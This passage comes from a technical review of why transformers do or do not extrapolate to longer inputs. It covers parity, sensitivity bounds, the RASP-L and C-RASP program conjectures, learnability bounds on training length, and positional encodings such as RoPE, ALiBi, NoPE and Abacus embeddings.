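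Chiang and Cholak tried to train a transformer with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings as the hand-built solution, but it did not learn parity, and neither did the many other versions they tried. They then varied the single weight in the hand-built solution that produces k/n. As the weight moved away from its correct value of 1, the error rose and fell rapidly, because changing the weight moves the mark. In a string with 500 ones, a weight of 1.002 puts the mark at position 501 and flips the answer, while in a string with three ones, the same error in the weight has almost no effect. Longer strings therefore require more exact weights, and an almost correct weight may do no better than a badly wrong one, so training gets little guidance.

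### The shrinking influence of one symbol

The hand-built network's low confidence has a more general cause. Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that changing one input symbol changes a transformer's final output by at most a constant divided by the input length.

If a single attention layer attends uniformly to n symbols, each symbol has a weight of 0.1 when n = 10 and 0.001 when n = 1,000. A trained network can give some symbols more weight, but its fixed parameters keep the attention scores between some limits −A and A. The largest possible weight on one position is therefore e^A / (e^A + (n − 1)e^(−A)). For A = 1, this is 0.45 when n = 10 and 0.007 when n = 1,000.

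If one symbol changes, the vector at its position may change a lot, but every other position receives the change only through attention, so it changes by about 1/n. The feed-forward network can magnify this by at most a fixed factor. In the next layer, each position again gives a weight of about 1/n to the position that changed a lot, and the other positions have only changed by about 1/n. The total change at each of these other positions is therefore still a constant divided by n. The constant grows with each layer, but the number of layers is fixed, so the final constant is fixed too.

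Parity requires opposite answers for strings that differ in one symbol, such as 1101 and 1100. As strings get longer, the outputs for such a pair must move closer together, so both approach the boundary between the two answers. The theorem limits the network's confidence but allows perfect accuracy, which the hand-built network achieves. Hahn proved a stronger result for hard attention, in which each head reads only its highest-scoring position. Fixing a small share of the symbols can make every head attend to those symbols, so the output depends on only a bounded number of the others. Parity depends on every symbol, so no such network can compute it.

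The constant matters a lot in practice. If scores can reach A = 10, one position can still receive more than 99.99% of the attention when n = 1,000, and its maximum share does not fall to half until n is about 485 million. At ordinary lengths, the argument therefore applies mainly to tasks like parity, where attention has to cover every symbol, and applies less to tasks where one head can pick out the relevant symbol.

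Dilution can still cause errors in those easier cases if training leaves the attention scores too small. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to report whether a string's first symbol is 1. Models trained on strings of length 10 were barely better than guessing at length 1,000. Multiplying the scores by log n fixed this completely, because the favoured position then kept its share of attention as the string grew. This scaling doesn't fix parity, where no single position should get a large share.

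### Sensitive functions have narrow solutions

Circuit bounds understate how hard parity is for transformers, and Hahn's bound doesn't rank it as any harder than reading the first symbol. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin, separates the two tasks with a measure called average sensitivity. A function's average sensitivity is the number of positions in a string where flipping the bit would change the answer, averaged over all 2^n strings of length n.

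Parity has an average sensitivity of n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Reading the first symbol has an average sensitivity of 1. For majority when n = 3, no single flip changes the answer for 000 or 111, but for each of the other six strings, two of the three flips do, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5. For any odd n, flipping a bit changes the majority only if the other bits are tied. For large n, the chance of a tie is about 0.8/√n, and there are n bits, so the average sensitivity is about 0.8√n. At n = 1,001, the average sensitivity is about 25 for majority and 1,001 for parity.

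Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its loss, a measure of error. A solution is a minimum of the loss, which is wide if many similar settings of the weights work almost as well and narrow if few do. Hahn and Rofin considered adding a tiny random change to the weights and averaging the squared change in the output over random strings. They proved that, for a network that answers +1 or −1, however small the change to the weights, this average is at least about the average sensitivity divided by n once strings are long enough. For parity this ratio is 1, which is also the average squared difference between the correct network's output and that of a network that outputs 0 on every string. For majority the ratio is 0.8/√n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the theorem does not rule out wide solutions.

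A highly sensitive network needs large weights, strong magnification by layer normalization, or both, and for parity this requirement grows with string length. A small random change to the weights usually disrupts the magnification and leaves a much less sensitive function. Nearly all weight settings near a parity solution therefore compute something else on long strings. A network with slightly inexact weights might classify every training string correctly and still fail on longer ones.

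In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 symbols, the parity solutions became steadily narrower as length increased. Solutions for majority and for reading the first symbol were orders of magnitude wider and changed little with length. Training still sometimes found a parity solution at a fixed short length. At length 25, the loss fell to zero just as the weights entered a very narrow region. Hahn and Rofin also trained networks on part of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, labelled by random functions. When applied to the remaining strings as well, the functions the networks learned were less sensitive than the true ones, especially when there were few training examples.

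The theorem describes the shape of the loss but does not prove that training must miss narrow minima. That inference relies on these experiments, the earlier failures on parity, and other evidence that gradient descent tends towards flatter solutions. The same theory predicts that parity becomes easy when a model writes the running parity after each symbol.

### Shortcuts that fit the training lengths

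At the lengths seen in training, networks can still handle parity well by using the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues described, which reproduce T steps of an automaton with far fewer than T layers. A shortcut can be correct, as the pairwise method above is. A 16-layer network reading 100 symbols has too few layers to update the state once per symbol, so any correct solution it finds has to be a shortcut.

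The parity shortcut of counting the ones fails on longer strings because an ordinary feed-forward network needs a lookup table to tell which totals are even, and has to learn each entry separately. About 96% of random 100-symbol strings have between 40 and 60 ones, and fewer than one in 10,000 has 30 or fewer. A network trained on these strings never sees a total above 100, but a random 500-symbol string typically has around 250 ones. Liu and colleagues point out that units with a periodic response, such as a sine wave, would remove the need for a lookup table.

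Unfamiliar position encodings explain only part of the errors on longer strings. When Liu and colleagues randomly shifted the positions so that training covered all those used in the test, accuracy improved but remained imperfect. Removing the encodings had a similar effect.

Shortcuts for S5 are limited by network depth. Each round of pairwise combination doubles the length covered, so a network of fixed depth can only cover strings up to a certain length. More varied training strings could fill gaps in a parity lookup table, but they would not raise this limit for S5.

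### How far the assumptions match real models

| Result | Attention | Numerical precision | Depth and other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass stays within TC0 (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) | Softmax | About log n bits | Fixed depth, no feeding back of outputs |
| The same bound, extended (Chiang) | Softmax | Any power of n bits | Fixed depth |
| Log depth is enough for regular languages (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) | Equal weight on all top-scoring positions | At least about log n bits | Depth grows with log n, modified layer normalization |
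| One symbol's influence shrinks as 1/n (Hahn) | Softmax | Unlimited | Fixed depth and weights, limited magnification |
| Hand-built parity network (Chiang and Cholak) | Softmax | Unlimited | Two layers, position encodings that depend on n |
| Sensitive functions have narrow solutions (Hahn and Rofin) | Softmax | Unlimited | Fixed depth, full view of the input, very long strings |

Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or fewer, regardless of input length. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) explains why theorists usually assume more. Uniform attention over n tokens gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero at fixed precision once n is large enough. Rounding makes a network weaker, so the TC0 limit still applies, but constructions that rely on exact fractions may break. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between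 1/2 and 1 are 1/256 apart. The fractions 300/500 and 301/500 round to the same value even though they require opposite parity answers, so a network would have to store the count in some other way.

Softmax attention and fixed depth are realistic assumptions for most language models. But Hahn and Rofin's result covers encoders, and they leave open whether it extends to decoder-only models, the design most language models use. The TC0 theorem also does not cover a language model that writes intermediate steps, because the model takes its earlier outputs as input.

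The negative results all apply to sufficiently long inputs, and none gives a length at which a particular language model should start to fail. Strobl and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to consider unlimited input lengths, partly because practical context windows keep growing.

Sensitivity also leaves some failures unexplained. Transformers have trouble with flip-flop strings, even though the answer depends on only a handful of symbols, and with the language of even-length strings of *a*s, where there is no symbol to flip.

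## Can theory predict which tasks will extrapolate?

For small transformers trained from scratch, theory can now predict fairly well which tasks will extrapolate to longer inputs. It cannot yet predict how far they will extrapolate, or how much training that takes. The best predictor so far is whether a program that only counts and compares can solve the task at every length. This explains the failures on parity. It also explains the failures on flip-flop strings and even-length strings of *a*s, which sensitivity does not explain.

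### A conjecture about short programs

The idea builds on RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. A RASP program has no loops or branches. Each line either changes every symbol separately, as a feed-forward network does, or gathers information from other positions, as attention does.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) argues that RASP includes operations that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn, so it defines a smaller language, RASP-L, in which all numbers are small integers. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or step from one to its neighbour, but it cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving a position to find the middle of the input.

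Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, a simple RASP-L program exists for the task, and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs. The conjecture is based on the idea that training finds the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. They consider this idea plausible but claim only that RASP-L programs are useful for predicting generalization.

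They tested the conjecture on seven tasks, using decoder-only transformers with learned positional encodings. An answer counted only if every symbol was right.

| Task | Simple RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another (2, 5 gives 2 3 4 5) | Yes | Nearly perfect up to length 150 after training up to 60 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median of 50% at length 60 after training only up to 10 |
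| Copy a string with no repeated symbols | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort numbers | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copy a string of two symbols that repeat | No | Failure |
| Add decimal numbers | No | No better than chance with five or more extra symbols |
| Parity | No | No better than chance with five or more extra symbols |

The two copying tasks show how the conjecture works. If all the symbols are different, the model can find the earlier occurrence of the symbol it has just written and copy the one after it, a rule that works at any length. If symbols repeat, many earlier positions match, so the model has to work out which position it has reached.

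The condition on training data matters too. When all the training examples of the counting task had the same length, the models did not generalize at all, even though the short program would still have solved the task.

Seven tasks is a small sample, and parity and addition were already known to be difficult. Zhou and colleagues provided better evidence by using the conjecture to redesign tasks. For addition, they marked matching digits with letters and wrote the answer from right to left, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7 with the answer b1a9. The markers remove the need for arithmetic on positions, and the reversed order lets each carry depend on the digit just written. After training on numbers of slightly more than 40 digits, most runs added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through every digit. With the markers but the usual digit order, which needs a much longer program,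 models failed on those long carries until the researchers added more of them to the training data. Models also generalized on parity once they wrote down the running answer.

They also tested a task on which their conjecture and a rival theory disagree. The task was to decide whether 20 bits are all 1s, and in training the last five bits were always 1. According to the rival theory, transformers learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data, which here ignores the last five bits. Under their conjecture, the transformer should instead learn the one-line RASP-L program, which checks every bit for a 0. The trained transformer was right on 100% of test strings with a 0 among the last five bits, consistent with their conjecture.

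*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions the general principle, arguing that a large network with random initial weights probably mixes many computations chaotically, so the existence of a short program does not make a task easy to learn. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict how far a model would generalize and that finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable. RASP-L also lacked a complete formal definition. Someone who failed to write a short program for a task could not prove that none existed, so the conjecture's negative predictions depended on the programmer's ingenuity.

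### Programs that count

C-RASP fixes this last problem because it has an exact definition. Yang and Chiang introduced it in 2024, and *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended it and linked it to learning.

A C-RASP program is a list of operations, each of which produces a value at every position in the string. Some operations produce true or false by checking which symbol is at the position, combining earlier results with "and" and "not", or comparing two counts. Others produce whole numbers by counting the positions so far at which an earlier result was true, adding or subtracting counts, or choosing between two counts. The program accepts the string if its last operation is true at the last position.

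This is a program for majority, defined here as having at least as many 1s as 0s:

1. *ones* = the number of 1s so far
2. *zeros* = the number of 0s so far
3. *accept* = (*ones* ≥ *zeros*)

Balanced brackets of one type take a few more lines:

1. *opened* = the number of opening brackets so far
2. *closed* = the number of closing brackets so far
3. *violation* = (*closed* > *opened*)
4. *violations* = the number of positions so far where *violation* was true
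5. *accept* = (*violations* = 0 and *opened* = *closed*)

On the string)( the bracket program runs as follows.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| *opened* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *closed* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *violation* | no | no | yes | no |
| *violations* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *accept* | no | yes | no | no |

The string has two brackets of each kind, so a program that compared only the totals would accept it. This program rejects it because the closing bracket at position 3 comes too early, and *violations* never returns to zero.

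A transformer can run such programs by averaging, which gives each count as a fraction of the length. Bhattamishra and colleagues found this averaging in trained models. Majority has depth one because it counts only symbols. The bracket program has depth two because *violations* counts the results of an earlier comparison, which requires a second layer of attention.

C-RASP is defined exactly, so it is possible to prove that some tasks have no C-RASP program. When a program reads a string of *n* copies of the letter *a*, each of its innermost counts eventually either stays the same or goes up by one with every new symbol. Comparing sums of these counts is then equivalent to checking whether a linear function of *n* exceeds a constant. A linear function crosses a constant at most once, so the result of the comparison eventually stops changing. The same reasoning applies to the counts that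 depend on those comparisons, and so on up to the last line of the program. Beyond some length, the program therefore accepts every string of *a*s or rejects every one. It cannot accept only the even lengths, and it cannot compute parity, because that would require the same alternation on strings of 1s.

Huang and colleagues also defined an extended C-RASP for transformers with learned absolute positional encodings. It adds periodic information, such as whether a position is even, and local information, such as which symbol came just before. This makes even-length strings of *a*s easy to recognize. Parity is still impossible, because one can surround every 1 with the same number of 0s, chosen so that the periodic and local tests give the same results at every 1. Flip-flop is impossible in both the original and extended versions.

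A different proof shows that extended C-RASP cannot express copying arbitrary strings. If an input of 2*N* symbols is split in half, then for any task that extended C-RASP can express, a summary of the first half in about *C* log *N* bits is enough to compute every output in the second half, where *C* depends on the program but not on *N*. Doubling *N* adds a constant number of bits to the summary but doubles the information in an arbitrary binary string, so long strings do not fit in the summary. Extended C-RASP cannot express addition either, because adding zero to a number amounts to copying it.

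### A guarantee for an idealized learner

If a task has a C-RASP program, some transformer can solve it at every length. Huang and colleagues proved that an idealized learner would find such a transformer.

For each length *n*, the learner takes the transformers that can read up to *n* symbols and keeps those that are right on every input of up to *n*/2 symbols. It then chooses one whose complexity is at or very near the minimum. Complexity is the sum of the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and a few similar quantities. If the task has a program in extended C-RASP, then for every *n* above some threshold N₀, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs of up to *n* symbols. The same holds for tasks with a program in basic C-RASP when the transformers have no positional encodings.

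The proof depends on the preference for simple networks. Since one program works at every length, a correct transformer of limited complexity always exists, so the learner never has to choose a much more complex one. Only finitely many algorithms fit under that limit. Each wrong one makes a mistake on some input, and the training data eventually include that input as the training length grows. Once the training length exceeds N₀, only correct algorithms are left.

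One part of the complexity measure deals with long inputs by penalizing attention that depends on position alone. If no training input has more than *n*/2 symbols, the data contain no information about how strongly a model should attend to positions farther away than that, so the penalty discourages arbitrary links between distant positions. Ordinary training has no such penalty, though Huang and colleagues argue that standard random initialization has a similar effect.

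The theorem's setting differs from real training in other ways too. The idealized learner is trained on every string up to length *n*/2 and finds almost the simplest perfect fit, while gradient descent uses only a sample and may reach a different solution. The theorem also gives no value for N₀.

The theory's negative result is weaker than "no program, no generalization". For a task beyond this learner's reach, such as addition, Huang and colleagues proved only that generalization fails when the test inputs are long enough compared with the training inputs. The model might still manage twice the training length. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nogueira and colleagues in which models trained on 15-digit additions could not add 20-digit numbers, although training on 30 digits led to some success at 60.

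### From guarantee to experiment

Huang and colleagues then compared the theory with ordinary training on eight algorithmic tasks and on 17 of the regular languages that Bhattamishra and colleagues had used. They trained on lengths up to 50 and tested on lengths up to 150. For the languages, they used the same all-or-nothing scoring of next-symbol predictions as the earlier study.

Extended C-RASP programs exist for 13 of the 17 languages, and the other four provably have none. Transformers with learned positional encodings generalized on the 13 and failed on the four. Nine of the languages have programs in basic C-RASP, and transformers without positional encodings also generalized on those nine. The algorithmic tasks followed the same pattern. For example, copying without repeats requires local information about position, and transformers generalized on it only with positional encodings.

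These results count against the hypothesis that transformers generalize only on star-free languages of dot-depth one. The transformers generalized on brackets nested at most 12 deep, a language of dot-depth 12, but failed on a version of flip-flop, which has dot-depth two. They also succeeded on brackets nested at most two deep, so the failure Bhattamishra and colleagues saw on that language probably came from the training set-up rather than a limit of the architecture.

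The experimenters searched for settings that worked well up to length 100, so only the results from lengths 101 to 150 measure generalization beyond the lengths used for selection. A string counted as correct only if every symbol was right, so a model that made independent errors on 1% of symbols would get just 37% of 100-symbol strings right. A failure could therefore reflect rare errors, like those Liu and colleagues found on flip-flop strings, or a complete breakdown, like the one seen on parity.

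### An automatic test for regular languages

With these methods, a forecaster still has to find a program or an impossibility proof for each new task. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (August 2026) replaces that work with an algorithm that determines whether basic C-RASP can express a given regular language.

The algorithm searches for counters that stay within fixed limits. It starts with counters that depend only on the symbols, then uses their values to define further counters. It stops when the counters distinguish everything the automaton must distinguish, or when new counters add no further distinctions. The basic example is a counter that tracks bracket depth in a language that limits how deeply brackets can nest, and the paper proves that every regular language in C-RASP can be built up from languages of this kind.

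The paper's main example is a pair of languages that look almost identical. Strings in (ab+bbaa)\* consist of any number of the blocks ab and bbaa, while (ab+aabb)\* uses aabb in place of bbaa. Only (ab+bbaa)\* is in C-RASP. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalized on (ab+bbaa)\* but not on (ab+aabb)\*.

Tracking the surplus, the number of *a*s minus the number of *b*s, shows the difference. The surplus returns to zero after every block in both languages, but it does not fully determine what can come next. In (ab+bbaa)\*, the surplus is −1 after both *b* and *bba*, but the next symbol must be *b* after *b* and *a* after *bba*. In (ab+aabb)\*, the surplus is 1 after both *a* and *aab*, but the next symbol can be either *a* or *b* after *a* and must be *b* after *aab*.

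For (*ab*+*bbaa*)\*, a second counter solves the problem. It adds 1 when the surplus moves from 0 to −1 and subtracts 1 when the surplus moves from −1 to −2. Every *bbaa* block makes both moves, so the counter is 1 between them and 0 otherwise, however long the string is. The matching counter for (*ab*+*aabb*)\* would add 1 for each move from 0 to 1 and subtract 1 for each move from 1 to 2. But an *ab* block makes only the first move, so the counter rises by 1 with each *ab*. It equals 1 after *a*, where either symbol can follow, and also after *abaab*, where only *b* can. To tell these cases apart, a model has to track whether the surplus was more recently 0 or 2, which is a flip-flop task.

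The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of different effects that strings can have on the automaton's states, not in the number of states. Parity has only two such effects, "switch" and "stay". An automaton with five states can have up to 5⁵ = 3,125, and the maximum grows very quickly with more states.

### What the 125 languages show

To test the predictions, the researchers collected 125 regular languages, 100 of which they generated systematically. For each language, they sampled 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, trained models on 80% of them, and tested the models on strings of up to 500 symbols. The models had no positional encodings and had to predict the automaton's state after every symbol. They made each prediction at a separator that followed the symbol, so they could not simply read the state off the latest symbol.

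Accuracy stayed close to perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages in C-RASP, but collapsed soon after length 50 on the others. The pattern held with ten times as much data, and also on a second set of 50 languages, which were more complex and had training strings of up to 200 symbols.

The selection procedure favours success. For each language, the researchers tried at least 54 configurations and chose the one that did best on the longest test strings among those with perfect accuracy at training lengths. They then retrained it from up to 1,000 random starting points until five runs were perfect at training lengths, and plotted the best of the five. The positive results therefore show that a well-chosen model can generalize on these languages, but not that a typical training run will. The same procedure makes the negative results more convincing, because even models chosen for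 their performance on long strings failed. Averages over the five runs show the same separation, but those runs still use the chosen configuration.

Many of the languages are also simple. One consists of the letters *aca* followed by any number of *a*s. Success across the set is good evidence that expressibility in C-RASP separates tasks that extrapolate from tasks that don't, but a practical task may be much more complicated than most of the tested languages that C-RASP can express.

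Other experiments have been less favourable. Li and Cotterell concluded in 2025 that transformers consistently fail outside a smaller class of languages within C-RASP. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* points out that they tested only three languages in C-RASP but outside that class, and trained models to accept or reject whole strings. The type of training could well matter. Strings of the form 010101 have a C-RASP program, but Butoi and colleagues' transformers, which used a different positional encoding, did not learn to recognize them reliably. The successful tests of C-RASP all gave the model feedback at every symbol, so its predictions are less secure when training provides only a final answer.

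All these models were small and trained from scratch. The researchers left out large language models because prompts and training data affect their results. However, they cite work by Jobanputra and colleagues that suggests the limits of C-RASP also apply to pretrained models.

### How much training length is enough?

C-RASP predicts that a model will generalize once its training strings are long enough, and a forecaster would like to know how long that is. For programs up to a given size, a sufficient length always exists. There are finitely many such programs, and for any two that define different languages, there is a shortest string on which they disagree. If the training data includes all strings up to the length of the longest of these, only programs that define the right language will fit it.

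Yang and colleagues (March 2026) proved that no algorithm can compute such a length for C-RASP in general. Their proof uses equations in whole numbers, such as x · y = z. They show how to write a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the numbers of *x*s, *y*s and *z*s in it solve a given system of equations. If the system has no solution, the program rejects every string. If the length were computable, one could find out whether the system has a solution by running the program on every string up to that length and checking whether it accepts any. But mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can determine whether a solution exists for all such equations.

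This result assumes a learner that sees every string up to the chosen length and fits them all perfectly, so it does not depend on the flaws of gradient descent.

Restricted versions of C-RASP do have computable bounds. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that for programs of depth one, the sufficient length is polynomial in the largest constant in the program. For majority, it is quadratic in that constant. Yang and colleagues proved an exponential bound for programs that match fixed-precision transformers. Since the number of strings is exponential in their length, this bound seemed to require a doubly exponential number of training examples.

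*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (September 2026) reduces that number. It measures strings in compressed form, where a thousand *a*s in a row are stored as the letter *a* and the number 1,000, which takes ten bits. For both restricted versions, the paper proves that any two different programs give different outputs on some string whose compressed length is polynomial in their size. The string may be very long, but it is repetitive enough to have a short description. To illustrate, suppose that programs of size 10 needed only the binary strings with compressed descriptions of up to 10² bits, instead of all binary strings of up to 2¹⁰ symbols. The number of examples would fall from more than 10³⁰⁸ to at most about 10³⁰. In general, it falls from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program.

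This helps with a case where transformers fail to generalize even though a C-RASP program exists. Parity has no C-RASP program unless the number of 1s is limited. If the limit is 2*k*, the program checks whether the number of 1s is 0, 2, 4, and so on up to 2*k*. Transformers still fail to generalize on this task, even for moderate limits. Every finite language has a C-RASP program for a similar reason, so the existence of a program doesn't help predict whether transformers will generalize on a task with a maximum length.

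Program size is more informative. Bounded parity needs a number of comparisons proportional to *k* (1,001 for *k* = 1,000), while the threshold task, which checks for more than *k* 1s, needs only one comparison, with a number about log₂ *k* bits long. The new bound on the number of training examples is therefore exponential in *k* for bounded parity but only polynomial in *k* for the threshold task. In the paper's experiments, transformers generalized almost perfectly on the threshold task and failed on bounded parity.

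The bounds support Zhou and colleagues' original conjecture, which required a short program and not just any program. But they are upper limits, so they do not prove that bounded parity needs exponentially many examples. They also cover fewer tasks than the predictor does. Neither restricted version includes balanced brackets, or even strings of the form 010101, although transformers generalize on both when they predict the legal next symbols.

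### Forecasting without a general bound

An uncomputable bound on training length does not mean that a typical task needs enormous training strings. In the experiments on 125 languages, a training length of 50 symbols was enough for good performance at several times that length. The difficult cases in the proof are programs that encode hard equations, and they have little in common with tasks like majority or balanced brackets. Someone may still be able to prove a modest bound for a specific task.

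The result means that any method of calculating a sufficient training length from a program's size will give too short a length for some programs. Tests on long inputs therefore remain inductive evidence unless a bound covers the kind of rule the model has learned.

Fixed precision makes a bound computable but rarely useful. If the bound were 2ˢ for a program of size *s*, a program of size 100 would have a bound of about 10³⁰ symbols on string length. These bounds also concern perfect agreement on every string, whereas a forecaster usually wants to know how often a model will be right on ordinary inputs of a certain length. Two rules that disagree on one rare string in a trillion could work equally well on those inputs, and none of these bounds measures how common the disagreements are.

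## How much does the encoding of position matter?

The positional encoding can determine whether a transformer extrapolates at all on tasks that depend on order, such as reversing a string or adding long numbers, but it makes almost no difference on parity. The largest gains come from encodings designed for a single task, and there is little evidence so far that those gains carry over to general language models.

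### How transformers represent order

Attention computes its scores from the contents of vectors, so an encoder without position information treats its input as an unordered collection. An absolute encoding adds a different vector at each position to the token's vector before the first layer. The learned version fills in a table of these position vectors during training, while the sinusoidal version, used in the original 2017 transformer, computes them with a formula. The sinusoidal entries for position i come in pairs, sin(i/c) and cos(i/c), where c differs from pair to pair and runs from about 1 to 10,000. Each pair is like a clock hand that turns a little at every position, at a speed set by c.

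Rotary encodings (RoPE) act inside attention instead. An attention score is the dot product of a query vector, from the position that gathers information, and a key vector, from the position that supplies it. RoPE splits both vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position. A query at position 9 turns by 9θ and a key at position 2 by 2θ, so the angle between them changes by 7θ. Positions 109 and 102 give the same change, so the score depends on the contents of the two tokens and the distance between them.

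ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance. With a penalty of 0.1 per position, a token 20 positions back loses 2 points, which divides its weight by about 7 relative to the current token. A token 200 positions back loses 20 points, which divides its weight by about 485 million, so ALiBi strongly favours recent tokens. The relative bias in T5, a Google language model, is more flexible because training sets the adjustment for each range of distances. All distances beyond a threshold share one value.

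A decoder-only transformer can also work with no positional encoding (NoPE), because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Suppose attention is uniform and only the marker at the start of the sequence contributes a 1. The average at position t is then 1/t, which reveals the position. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) proves that one layer can recover absolute positions this way and that later layers can then use the distances between them. But the difference between neighboring positions shrinks quickly, from 0.009 for positions 10 and 11 to 0.000004 for positions 500 and 501. Huang and colleagues point out that this signal is weaker than the information a transformer can get from absolute encodings.

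Most of these schemes produce unfamiliar values on long inputs. If no training string has more than 40 symbols, a learned table has untrained vectors from position 41 on. The lower-frequency components of a sinusoidal encoding reach angles they never reached in training, RoPE produces rotations for new distances, and ALiBi's penalties grow beyond their old range. Delétang and colleagues plotted the first-layer activations of a transformer trained to reverse strings of up to 40 symbols. The activations looked similar at lengths 40 and 50 but completely different at length 150. Training doesn't determine what the later layers do with such activations, and accuracy at familiar lengths doesn't reveal the problem. On one task, Liu and colleagues found that a sinusoidal encoding was about as accurate as a simple linear one at the training length, but much worse at twice that length.

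### Making long positions familiar

The plot is only suggestive, since activations could change on long inputs without causing the errors. A better test is to make the positions familiar and see which tasks improve. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues ran this test on the 15 tasks of Delétang and colleagues, with the same training and test lengths, in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023).

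At each training step, they drew one position per symbol at random from the range 1 to 2,048 and sorted the positions. A string of four symbols might get positions 112, 587, 1,340 and 1,911 at one step and 9, 60, 61 and 2,000 at the next. The positions give the order of the symbols but not the distance between them. Since training covers the whole range, a string of 500 symbols uses no new position values. The method works with any of the standard encodings. The table gives the best result for each approach on eight of the tasks.

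| Task | No encoding | Best standard encoding | Best randomized encoding | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing duplicate | 52.5 | 56.5 | 100.0 | 50 |
| Reverse string | 52.8 | 62.3 | 95.1 | 50 |
| Duplicate string | 52.8 | 51.7 | 75.1 | 50 |
| Binary addition | 50.1 | 54.3 | 64.5 | 50 |
| Bucket sort | 23.7 | 91.9 | 100.0 | 20 |
| Cycle navigation | 61.9 | 37.6 | 73.6 | 20 |
| Simple modular arithmetic | 20.1 | 24.2 | 28.1 | 20 |
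| Parity | 51.9 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 50 |

Over all 15 tasks, randomizing the position encodings raised the best score by 12.0 percentage points on average, and by 43.5 points on missing duplicate. The number of tasks with a score of at least 90% rose from two to four. Unfamiliar positions were therefore probably the main obstacle on missing duplicate and string reversal. On parity, the score stayed close to chance, so the main obstacle was something else. One would expect this, because the answer to a parity task does not depend on order.

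The scores without any encoding show why NoPE needs a decoder. Without positions, the blanks these encoders had to fill in are all represented identically, so the network has to write the same symbol in each. Always writing the more common symbol of a random binary string would score 52.8% at these lengths, and the networks scored exactly that on duplication and reversal.

Randomizing positions also speeds up training. On the missing duplicate task, it reached 90% accuracy about 35 times faster than training on strings of up to 500 symbols. But the designer has to choose the maximum position in advance, and Ruoss and colleagues warn that with a much larger range, the model might not see enough of the positions during training.

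### No encoding suits every task

Results from 2023 also supported leaving out the positional encoding (NoPE). Kazemnejad and colleagues trained decoder-only transformers with about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, including copying, addition, sorting and parity. They compared NoPE with sinusoidal encodings, RoPE, ALiBi and T5's relative bias. On most tasks, they trained on lengths up to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40. All the models did well at the training lengths. At longer lengths, NoPE had the best average rank, closely followed by T5's bias, then ALiBi, with RoPE and sinusoidal encodings behind. The NoPE models' attention patterns were most similar to those of the models with T5's bias, which suggests that the NoPE models had learned to use relative distances.

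An average rank only compares the encodings with each other, so even the top-ranked one may still have performed poorly. Absolute encodings were also at a disadvantage because the higher positions never appeared in training. Huang and colleagues made sure that all positions appeared, and found learned absolute encodings more powerful than NoPE.

A larger comparison from October 2026, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson), found that no positional encoding was best overall. It trained every combination of nine encodings and three model sizes on inputs of size 8 to 32, then tested each combination on sizes up to 256. A combination passed if at least one of its five runs stayed above 90% at every size, after adjusting for guessing. Sinusoidal encodings worked for looking up the symbol at a given position. Relative encodings worked for finding the previous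 occurrence of the current symbol and reporting what came after it, a task on which 5 of the 27 combinations passed.

On balanced brackets with no depth limit, only one run succeeded, and it used a medium-sized NoPE model with a start marker. The NoPE models of Bhattamishra and colleagues had extrapolated well on this task, but to much smaller multiples of the training length. No combination succeeded on parity or binary addition. Each run had only 8,192 training examples, so more data might have changed some of these results.

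### Lining up the digits

Transformers add much more accurately when the encoding indicates which digits share a place value. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) introduced Abacus embeddings, which count each digit's position from the start of its own number instead of from the start of the input. They write every number with its units digit first, so 384 + 57 = 441 becomes 483 + 75 = 144.

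| Token | 4 | 8 | 3 | + | 7 | 5 | = | 1 | 4 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Abacus position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

To compute the tens digit of the answer, at ordinary position 9, the network needs the 8 at position 2 and the 5 at position 6, which are 7 and 3 places back. For two 20-digit numbers, the tens digits would be 42 and 21 places back, and for two 100-digit numbers, 202 and 101. A network that learned the distances from short sums will therefore attend to the wrong positions in longer ones. Abacus gives all three tens digits the number 2, however long the sum is.

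The network still has to learn the arithmetic. It must find that 4 + 7 gives 1 with a carry, that 8 + 5 plus the carry gives 4 with another carry, and that 3 plus that carry gives 4.

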